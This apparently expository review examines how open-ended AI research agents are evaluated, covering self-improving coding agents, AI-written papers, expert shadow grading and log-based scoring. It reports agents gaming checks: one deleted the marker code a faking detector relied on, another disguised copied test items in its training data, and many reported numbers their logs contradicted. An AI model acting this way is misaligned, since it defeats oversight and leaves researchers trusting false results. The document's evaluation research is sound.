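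After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the gains are more informative than the absolute scores. The archive contributed to these gains, since the best agent's ancestry included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a variant of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse overall. Some of the improvement was general, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without training on it.

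Like POET, the machine used stepping stones, but it didn't create new problems. The benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents were fixed. No step measured novelty or assessed whether a change was interesting. If an agent acquired an ability that the coding tasks didn't use, its score would stay the same and the program wouldn't favour it for that ability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents "as in true open-ended processes".

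Later systems have changed how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure calculated over a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and calls them fully open-ended. That use of the term is generous, because a person can still decide what counts as success even when a system can rewrite its whole search method.

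A fixed target also encourages reward hacking. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to stop its language model from faking tool use. The model sometimes made up a tool's results, including passing tests, without running the tool. The researchers added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool, and their detector treated any copy of a marker in the model's text as a sign of faking. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, against its instructions. The model could still fake results, but the detector could no longer catch it. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

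## Research agents graded by reviewers and experts

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own code, but people chose the tasks that determined its score. Other researchers have let language models choose their own tasks.

### Agents that pick their own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B, a small language model, choose its own tasks. The agent worked in the folder that held its own source code, where it could list, read and write files. Its instructions encouraged it to be curious, and in each run it proposed a task, planned a solution, ran some code and looked at the output. It could also save notes to a file, and it carried only these over to the next run.

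The agent solved its own tasks very well, but most of them were dull. Over several runs without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where such exercises are common. The agent also sometimes repeated a task because it had failed to record that the task was finished, or had saved the result without saying what the task was. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers told it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. These notes served the same purpose as the archive in novelty search.

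These are informal observations of a very small model, but they illustrate a general problem with grading self-chosen tasks. An agent can succeed every time by choosing easy ones.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tried something similar with real research and a much stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol. Fujimura set only a broad area, new technology applied to a societal problem. The agent had to list at least six recent technologies, look for fields where they remove an obstacle, and write at least twelve questions. It then discarded any question whose answer followed from definitions or that no public data could settle. After scoring the rest and getting a critique from another model, it chose one question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Fujimura reported five consecutive runs, all of which produced a finished paper without research advice from people.

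The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage, but the runs kept returning to the same material. AlphaEarth, a set of numerical summaries of satellite images, was on the agent's list of technologies in all five runs and played a part in four of the five chosen studies. The last two studies used the same US wetland inventory. The first question the agent wrote in every run was about heat. The runs weren't supposed to have access to one another, so the agents weren't copying. Fujimura thinks the procedure was partly responsible, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

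The instructions had a large influence too. In 13 earlier development runs, Fujimura varied the sentences that set the research area. When the field was computer science, the agents studied topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one of these runs, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or deduplication, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and compute time. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment. But it suggests that a person who writes one sentence of an agent's instructions may still be choosing most of what it studies.

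The papers appear to be mediocre. Two AI models that had no part in the research gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 and rated their novelty low to middling. In 19 of 20 reviews, the models judged that the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. No human expert has yet published grades for the papers. Fujimura decided to count a pilot run as one of the five after seeing the results of three later runs, and disclosed this. The perfect completion rate means little because the agents chose their questions partly for feasibility.

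### How The AI Scientist chooses ideas

Human reviewers have assessed papers from a better-known system, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which carries out machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. People supply a small working experiment, such as code that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A language model then builds an archive of ideas, reading the earlier ones before it proposes the next, a method that Lu and colleagues borrowed from research on open-endedness. It writes a plan for each idea and scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. Finally, it searches a database of papers and discards ideas too close to published work.

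In principle, the reviews of finished papers go back into the archive and guide later ideas. In the 2024 experiments, Lu and colleagues saved time by generating the ideas without waiting for the reviews. This did not lower the average review score, but the system produced a list of proposals rather than a research programme in which one result leads to the next question.

The novelty check passed 515 of 616 ideas across three topics and four language models. Each model checked its own ideas, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge models tend to overrate. One model gave an idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty, but the system's automated reviewer rejected the resulting paper, which had described a slightly worse result as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues also found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. The check could not detect this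 similarity because it compared ideas only with published papers.

### One good score out of three

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version that doesn't need starting code. They gave it the theme of a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop covered the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. The team submitted three manuscripts, and the reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

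One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two scored below the threshold. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the manuscripts themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

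The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, a set of three papers would have at least one acceptance 97% of the time, and about two on average. One acceptance in three is no better than an ordinary set of submissions would achieve, and these three were the best of a larger number. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have written the same three papers without human filtering, only at greater cost. But someone would still have had to pick them out from the others, and a self-directed agent needs to be able to do that itself.

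### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers independently. According to the summary by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on only about half of those, each accepts 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements. A single acceptance is therefore partly luck, even when the reviewers are careful and nobody has selected the evidence.

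Selective reporting makes the problem worse, because a developer can use an AI system to write many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 22 has about a 90% chance of at least one success. At the $15 per paper that Lu and colleagues reported in 2024, those 22 papers would cost $330. An acceptance is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the failures. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by disclosing all three of their submissions and using only one venue.

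Automated reviewing is cheap enough to cover every paper, including the failures. Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, with both scoring 66%. Measured against another committee's decisions, human reviewers wrongly rejected 52% of good papers and wrongly accepted 17% of bad ones. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer wrongly rejected 17% and wrongly accepted 52%. If 10 of 100 AI-written papers deserved acceptance, reviewers with the human error rates would accept about five of those 10 and 15 of the other 90. The automated reviewer would accept about eight of the 10 and 47 of the others, which makes it a poor filter for a system that produces mostly weak papers.

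A reviewer who sees only the paper cannot detect some faults. An agent that tries twenty versions of an experiment and reports the best one can write the same paper as an agent that tried one version and was right. Fujimura cites *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), by Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah, on four such faults: choosing an unsuitable benchmark, letting test data leak into training, misusing a metric, and selecting results after seeing them. Luo and colleagues found that logs and code reveal these faults far more effectively than the final paper does.

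In one of Fujimura's own runs, for example, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. As planned, it repeated the test with scrambled data, which changed the result as much as the real data did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify its claim in such a case, but it ignored the rule in the abstract of its first draft. A reviewing model with access to the agent's records caught this, and the agent then rewrote its main result to say that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

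### Grading by the people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper. They then had the paper's original authors, who had spent months on that question, grade the result as a conference submission in place of anonymous reviewers. They call this a shadow evaluation. It supplies a human reference and has little in common with artificial life's neutral shadow, which removes selection.

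They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the data it started from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 of model credits, additional computing time for experiments and full access to the web. The human papers were not yet public, so neither agent could look up the answer.

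| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents were good at the practical work. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each ...".

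Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes in the logs. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable, and rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. They responded uncreatively to problems. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. They also failed to backtrack. The TabPFN agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it never returned to the search and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

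The agents' other two failures were having little sense of their resources and drifting from their instructions. Each agent left more than half of its model credits unspent, and the personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether these failures were specific to one model or the software around it, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset with shifted data, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution.

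The evidence is detailed but covers only two papers, and stronger models have since replaced both models tested. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. These factors probably don't explain such low grades, since AI reviewers with no stake in the question had raised many of the same objections. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have led them to write up a negative result when they might otherwise have admitted that they had no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they released reviews and logs so others could check their interpretation.

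A more basic limit here is that people set both questions. A shadow evaluation can assess how an agent chooses hypotheses, but not whether it would have chosen a question worth six days of work. The method would be hard to extend to questions the agent chooses itself, because it relies on a person who has already studied the same question in depth.

### Newer models on assigned questions

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) have already run a larger test with some of those models in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a good follow-up would need to achieve. Nine agents each wrote a separate paper for every one of the 15 proposals, with no time limit. A judge model then checked each paper, along with its code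 and logs, for honesty, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard for success.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. The most common problems were that papers didn't match their own code and that they reported numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6-Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed.

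No paper passed, partly because a single unmet item fails the whole paper. GPT-6-Astra met 84% of the items about the scientists' requirements. A paper with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 such items would meet all of them only 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items on success, four of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers reached the scientist's standard. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other models needs confirmation from a different judge, but its role as judge can't explain why its own papers failed.

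Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the logs and found two of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues had described. In 34 runs the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 58 it checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a checking program that used the same schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent kept trusting it.

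Lee and colleagues had good reason to assign the questions, because when an agent chooses its own, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Assigning the questions isolates execution but doesn't test how well the agent chooses questions. The trials that let the agent choose had weaker grading. Fujimura relied on AI reviewers, and Lu and colleagues filtered the ideas before human reviewers saw them.

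### Diagnosing the process

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for faults in how agents work instead of grading the final result. They made 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. In each task, they gave the agent what scientists already knew and what remained puzzling, but withheld the paper's method and findings. In 30 tasks the agent had an explicit target, such as a human record to beat. The other 70 were open-ended, with no number the agent could use to measure its progress. For these, Fei and colleagues judged whether the agent's work was rigorous and consistent, not whether it reached the published conclusion.

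This study can't show whether agents do worse without a target, because its two groups of tasks differ in their scientific fields and in the kind of contribution they call for. Fei and colleagues therefore report the groups separately and don't compare them. "Open-ended" also has a limited meaning here, because the puzzle still comes from a paper that people chose to write.

Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding software attempted every task, producing 800 research logs. Human experts read a sample of the logs and listed 45 kinds of failure, from the first idea to the final review. Fei and colleagues conclude that most of these failures stem from one weakness: agents do not check their conclusions against their evidence, revise them when they fail, or ask whether the approach was sound. This fits the unproductive persistence that Kirgis and colleagues observed and the lenient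 checking that Lee and colleagues found.

The conclusion is less certain than the list of failures. Human experts found it harder to agree on failures of reflection than on failures that leave a visible trace, such as code that contradicts a report. Fei and colleagues also treat labels for failures of depth and adaptability as less reliable. They argue that the weakness lies in the models rather than the software around them, because it appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. But six combinations used the same software, and no model ran with more than one kind, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

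Reading 800 full logs by hand was impractical, so Fei and colleagues built a judge that could open an agent's files and run its code. On 50 logs that experts had also labelled, it found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 64% for a language model that read only the transcript, in one pass. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.75 for their judge and 0.53 for the transcript-only model. Their judge also had more detailed instructions and worked in several steps, so access to the files may not account for the whole improvement.

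## Open-Endedness Bench: scoring the research log in place of the result

An agent's research log is the step-by-step record of its messages, its actions and their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by checking what it wrote in the log against what its experiments showed. The method uses no correct answer or final score, which makes it a natural candidate for judging agents that choose their own questions.

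### What a final score leaves out

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a final score can misstate what an agent is able to do, fail to predict how it will perform in real use, or hide dangerous steps it took. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the fix from a later version of the project.

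Their main example is a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Using logs from 13 models, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. For example, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the policy when a customer persisted.

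One objection is that long logs need a judge model to read them, and the judge must then be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps, and they recommend checking the judge's labels against human ones. But human readers can disagree too. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluations, the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

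### Turning a log into a graph

Shi and colleagues avoid such broad questions. Their judge model, GLM-5.3 for most runs, reads the log five steps at a time and picks out two kinds of item:

- **Statements** are the agent's beliefs, conjectures, predictions, questions, untested assumptions and retractions.
- **Acts** are things the agent did: testing an expectation, gathering evidence before a change, carrying out work, or revising earlier work after contrary evidence.

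The judge must quote the log for every item, and a program discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the log word for word. The judge then answers narrow questions, such as whether two statements mean the same thing or whether a test bears on a particular prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. Ordinary code uses these answers to build a graph that links statements to the acts that tested them.

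Every statement starts as untested, and only evidence returned by an executed action can support or contradict it. Suppose an agent writes that a lower learning rate will help, and an hour later writes that it did, without running the experiment. Someone reading only the prose would see a hypothesis and its confirmation, but the idea is still untested in the graph. Reading only the actions is not enough either, because a careful test of a hypothesis can look the same as trying settings at random.

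The quotations also make it hard for an agent to pretend it had predicted a surprise, because each statement enters the graph at the step where it first appeared. This works only if the surrounding software writes the log, so that the agent can't edit it. A matching quotation proves that the words were in the log, but the judge may still have misunderstood them.

### Opportunities taken over opportunities offered

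Most of the scores follow one rule:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a particular response. When an agent launches an experiment, it has an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. When evidence contradicts one of its ideas, it has an opportunity to repair the idea or explain why it failed. Shi and colleagues apply the rule to three of their four competence scores.

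| Competence score | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Average of four shares: beliefs that earlier results settle; settled beliefs that claim no more than the results showed; assumptions that the agent later tested; and untested beliefs that their first test confirmed |
| Experiment | Average of two shares: tests that changed the standing of a stated idea, and experiments whose result the agent read, judged and did not later withdraw |
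| Revision | Share of contradicted ideas that the agent repaired or explained |
| No reward hacking | 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of times the agent manipulated the evaluation |

In one run, 33 of 59 tests changed the standing of a stated idea, and the agent read and judged the results of 30 of 62 experiments. The run's experiment score was the average of these two shares, 0.52. Evidence contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent dealt with all three. But the run received no revision score, because a share counts only if it is based on at least five opportunities.

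The reward-hacking score uses a count of offences so that a single one still lowers the score in a long run. One offence lowers it from 1 to 0.5, and three lower it to 0.25. Shi and colleagues never combine the four scores into one.

They also describe each agent's style with six traits, on which neither end counts as better:

- how much of its output goes on acting and how much on thinking
- whether it pursues one subject at a time or several
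- whether it refines old ideas or tests new ones
- whether it changes subject or persists after a failure
- whether its new ideas reuse mechanisms that have already worked in the run
- whether it states hypotheses before its experiments or interprets the results afterwards

### Wins that were not real

Shi and colleagues converted 119 existing logs, covering 12 tasks from three benchmarks, and ran no agents of their own. Ninety-one logs came from PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gives an agent ten hours on one processor to train a small language model for a particular test. Twenty came from Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design. The other eight came from a "speedrun" in which agents try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible.

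Chip-Bench and the speedrun both record the real results of experiments, which let Shi and colleagues compare the agents' own verdicts with those results for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench.

| Agent's verdict | Speedrun: beat the run's best so far | Chip-Bench: beat the run's best so far | Speedrun: a later experiment built on it | Chip-Bench: a later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
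| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. The agents' verdicts were still somewhat informative on the speedrun, where experiments they called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than the other experiments were. On Chip-Bench, the verdicts were essentially uninformative.

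The false wins did more damage on the speedrun because agents there nearly always built on a result they considered an improvement. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on a false win. Chip-Bench agents built on claimed improvements no more often than on other results, so their verdicts had less influence on what they did next.

The standard is strict. An agent may be right that a change improved on an older version, even if neither version beats the best of the run, and some of the "false" claims could be correct in this sense. But noise appears to be the main cause of false claims on the speedrun, because rerunning the same configuration changes the result by more than most real changes do.

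Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 speedrun attempts by 18 models. To keep noise out of the records, the organisers require an agent that claims a record to train its model eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average must clear a margin that luck alone would pass about one time in a thousand. This protects the leaderboard, but an agent can still spend days on ideas suggested by a lucky result. Prime Intellect found that stronger models repeated borderline experiments before deciding, while weaker ones abandoned a whole family of ideas after one bad run.

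Other evaluators have also begun to follow individual claims through a log. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) combines the evidence for a claim from every round of an industrial project. It keeps the claim only after checking whether the experiments ran properly, whether the change caused the result, and where the finding applies. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) tracks several interdependent claims through a single run, in which later stages use the agent's earlier outputs.

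### New ideas late in the run

The result closest to open-endedness is that more successful agents tended to test more new ideas late in a run. Shi and colleagues ranked the runs of each task by their final results and looked for habits that correlated with a better rank. The number of steps had almost no correlation with rank (0.03). The strongest correlation (0.53) was with the number of ideas that an agent first tested in the second half of its run, though it fell to 0.36 after they divided the number of ideas by the number of steps. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did.

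Results from Chip-Bench suggest why this might help. An agent's fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. They succeeded about as often as earlier attempts, but their improvements were smaller. On the speedrun, first attempts at an idea produced 72% of the gains.

This is moderate evidence that continued exploration leads to better results, but a good model may both explore more and score higher for other reasons. Shi and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task. The higher-scoring run tried more new ideas late in 11 of 16 pairs. If late exploration were unrelated to score, a result of 11 or more would still occur about one time in ten. They also chose this behavior because it had the strongest correlation of those they examined, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

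Prime Intellect's account of the speedrun puts more weight on retesting old ideas, which a count of ideas tested for the first time leaves out. The strongest models retested changes that had failed earlier, because an idea that does nothing in one training recipe may help in another. Claude Opus 5 set one of its records by retesting a setting in this way.

Although the ideas were new to the run, Prime Intellect reports that they were all similar to published methods, that the models mostly found the same ones, and that no run produced a fundamentally new method.

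### Comparing the cheating flags with an outside audit

Shi and colleagues could check their reward-hacking score against the rulings that PostTrainBench's own auditor had published for 90 of the 91 runs. They counted a run as flagged if their method found at least one instance of reward hacking in it.

| Test that the agent trained for | Runs flagged by Shi and colleagues | Runs the auditor ruled to be cheating |
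|---|---|---|
| BFCL (using software tools) | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA (science) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 23 of 91 | 11 of 90 |

The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditor ruled to be cheating. It missed the other because the log did not include the script that prepared the training data. But it flagged 23 runs in all, so more than half of its flags had no matching ruling.

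Not all of those 13 flags are errors. The auditor looked for only two violations, training on test items and using a forbidden model, while Shi and colleagues also count violations such as reporting a score on part of a test as if it covered the whole. In three of the four instances they found among the GPT models, the agent had rerun the same recipe from different random starting points and kept the best result, which the auditor was not checking for.

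Other disagreements may be about what counts as training on the test. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 instances, and 22 of them involved training data written from test items. Typically, the agent looked at which test items its model had failed, wrote new examples to cover them, and tested again. Whether that is training on the test depends on how closely the new examples resemble the test items.

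The auditor is also a language model, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss cheating or flag honest work. The comparison therefore shows that two automated judges mostly agree about the clearest cases. Eight of the 11 cases come from a single test, BFCL, so there is little evidence about how well the method detects cheating on other tests.

BFCL also illustrates why a flag is weak evidence of intent. The "train" section of its public data contains the test items, and Rank and colleagues found that one agent often trained on it without recognising the problem. Other violations were harder to excuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 once copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, apparently to disguise them.

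How much the extra flags matter depends on how the log is used. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in a search for rare, serious incidents, it is most important not to miss any, since a person can check the flags by hand. 23 flags in 91 runs are few enough to check that way. False alarms matter more when estimating how often each model cheats, because they would distort the comparison between models.

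### Agents that don't write down their reasoning

On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 5 had an average experiment score of 0.08, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both scored 0.51. Yet Opus 5 achieved the second-best result in Prime Intellect's speedrun. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low if its log omits its reasoning. An experiment earns full credit only if the agent wrote down what it was testing and what it concluded, so unwritten reasoning is scored the same as no reasoning. Opus 5 also had too few recorded opportunities to receive a revision score.

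The same gap may affect the style traits. Shi and colleagues found that differences between models explained a median of 43% of the variation in a trait, compared with 7% for differences between tasks, and concluded that research habits depend more on the model than on the task. One of the largest differences was in how often models stated an idea before testing it. The two Claude models did this for only 2% to 3% of their ideas, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2 did it for at least a third. But a log that leaves out an agent's reasoning also leaves out many of the hypotheses formed there, so some of this difference could reflect what each company allows into the log.

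Some scores are much steadier than others. When the same judge scored a log twice, the evidence and experiment scores changed by about 0.05 on average, well below the typical difference between models. The revision score changed by 0.16, compared with a difference of 0.25 between models. The score for whether an agent refines old ideas or tests new ones changed by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 difference between models. An evaluator interested in open-endedness would care most about this last score, but a single scoring is weak evidence of which of two models explores more.

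### Gaming the scores

An agent that knew the scoring rules could try to look like a better researcher than it is. Shi and colleagues anticipated five ways to do this, including stating many trivial hypotheses, citing its own earlier thoughts as evidence, and admitting mistakes without changing anything. Their main defence is to give statements no credit unless an executed action backs them up. An agent also gains little by avoiding predictions, because every experiment it launches still counts as an opportunity to make one.

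These defences are untested, because nobody has yet trained or prompted an agent to do well on the scores. Trivial experiments look like the most obvious weakness. An agent could predict that training for twice as long will slightly reduce a model's error, run the experiment, and correctly report that the error fell. Its conclusion would be justified, but it would have learned nothing useful. The judge model in OMNI is meant to reject such boring tasks, but none of the four competence scores depends on whether a question was worth asking.

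Scoring a run with this method took a median of 652 calls to the judge model, which Shi and colleagues consider acceptable for evaluating finished runs but too many for a training reward. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) instead uses the results of automatic checks during the run to score an agent's choice of direction, its execution and its use of feedback separately. It therefore needs no judge model, and anyone can reproduce its figures. But somebody has to supply those checks, which is difficult when the agent has chosen a question that nobody prepared for.

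Shi and colleagues can calculate their scores without such checks, but they needed them for their most informative findings. Only the real results recorded by two of the benchmarks let them show that most claimed improvements were false. People also set all 12 tasks. The agents chose which methods to try, but not what to improve or what counted as cheating. If an agent chose its own question, somebody would still have to write the rules the judge uses to check for reward hacking, and an agent that wrote them itself could permit whatever it planned to do.

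No outside group appears to have published a test or critique of the benchmark yet. Shi and colleagues have released their code, the converted logs and all of the judge's answers, so other researchers can check the disputed flags without rerunning the agents.

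## Applying an activity count to an agent's research log

The scores in Open-Endedness Bench track a statement only until an experiment supports or contradicts it. They don't measure how long the agent keeps using the idea afterwards, which Bedau and Packard designed evolutionary activity to count. A research log contains most of the data this count needs, since it shows when an idea first appears and when the agent returns to it or drops it. Researchers have already tried the count on a large record of human invention, the patent system.

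### Citations as activity

*Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Skusa and Bedau, 2003) applied activity statistics to patents. *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records* (Buchanan, Packard and Bedau, 2010) did the same for more than three million patents that the United States issued over 33 years.

In the patent record, the component is the individual patent, and its activity is the number of citations it has received from later patents. Applicants have to cite the earlier inventions on which their own depend, and patent examiners add citations where necessary, so researchers don't have to judge which inventions are connected. Reed Artificial Life Lab's *Evolution of Technology* compares a patent to an organism and a citation to the birth of a daughter species, and notes that patent records, unlike fossils, are virtually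 complete. But patents never go extinct in this scheme. A patent's count can only rise, and the average patent kept collecting citations at a roughly constant rate. Total activity therefore always grows, and it is more informative to look at which patents are cited unusually often.

Buchanan and colleagues compared the real patent record with a neutral shadow. Each time the patent office issued a patent, their program issued a shadow patent that cited the same number of earlier patents, chosen at random with equal probability. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent. The top ten all concerned ink-jet printing, stents (tubes that hold blood vessels open) or PCR, a method of copying DNA. Buchanan and colleagues concluded that the content of these patents explains their success, and that technology evolves by natural selection.

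Buchanan and colleagues then corrected the count for several distortions. The number of citations in an average patent had roughly tripled, so they gave each citation less weight as citations became more common. They also adjusted for fields that cite more heavily than others. The largest change came from discounting citations between patents with the same owner. Canon owned most of the leading ink-jet patents, and its later patents cited its earlier ones heavily. When such citations were given a quarter of the normal weight, the ink-jet patents fell sharply in the ranking and the stent patents rose, although all three technologies stayed among the leaders.

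One version of the count favours inventions that lead to other kinds of invention. Patent examiners classify each patent at five levels, from broad to narrow. If two patents differ at the d narrowest levels, a citation between them has a weight of 1 + 2ᵈ. A citation from the same narrow category therefore counts 2, and one from an entirely different part of the classification counts 33. The three technologies again ranked highest. This is some evidence that they were broadly useful, but the formula doesn't discount citations within a company, so Canon's frequent citations of its own patents could have raised the ink-jet patents' scores here too.

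### What counts as chance

The shadow patents rule out only one kind of luck. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) models another kind, in which people copy one another. Each new citation usually repeats one that someone else has recently made, and occasionally goes to a patent that nobody has cited before. If patent A has nine recent citations and patent B has one, A is nine times as likely to receive the next, whereas in Buchanan and colleagues' shadow they have equal chances. Copying can therefore make a few patents enormously popular even if none is better than the rest, which can't happen in the shadow.

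Bentley and colleagues compared this model with 16.5 million citations from patents filed since 1963. Under copying, the share of patents with v citations should fall roughly as v to the power −α, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The patent data follow such a line only above about ten citations. For patents on compact discs, α was 2.96. From that figure and patent filing rates, the model predicted an α of 3.11 for automobile patents, where the measured value was 3.23, and 3.70 for all patents, where it was 3.75.

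These predictions are close, but they come from a formula fitted to much smaller simulations, and the model doesn't explain the departure below ten citations. Bentley and colleagues suggest that the legal duty to cite relevant patents means some continue to be cited that would have been forgotten under copying alone. They also acknowledge that selection and copying often produce indistinguishable patterns, so the patents don't settle which is responsible. PCR's lead over a shadow in which popularity has no effect is therefore weak evidence that PCR was valuable, though nobody doubts that it was.

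The same choice would arise with a research agent. An agent that rereads its own notes before each decision sees some ideas ten times and others once, and may return to an idea mainly because it appears often in the notes. If the shadow gave every idea an equal chance, these returns would be counted as selection. A better shadow would pick ideas in proportion to how often they appear in the notes, and would probably leave a smaller surplus.

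### A curious search through artificial worlds

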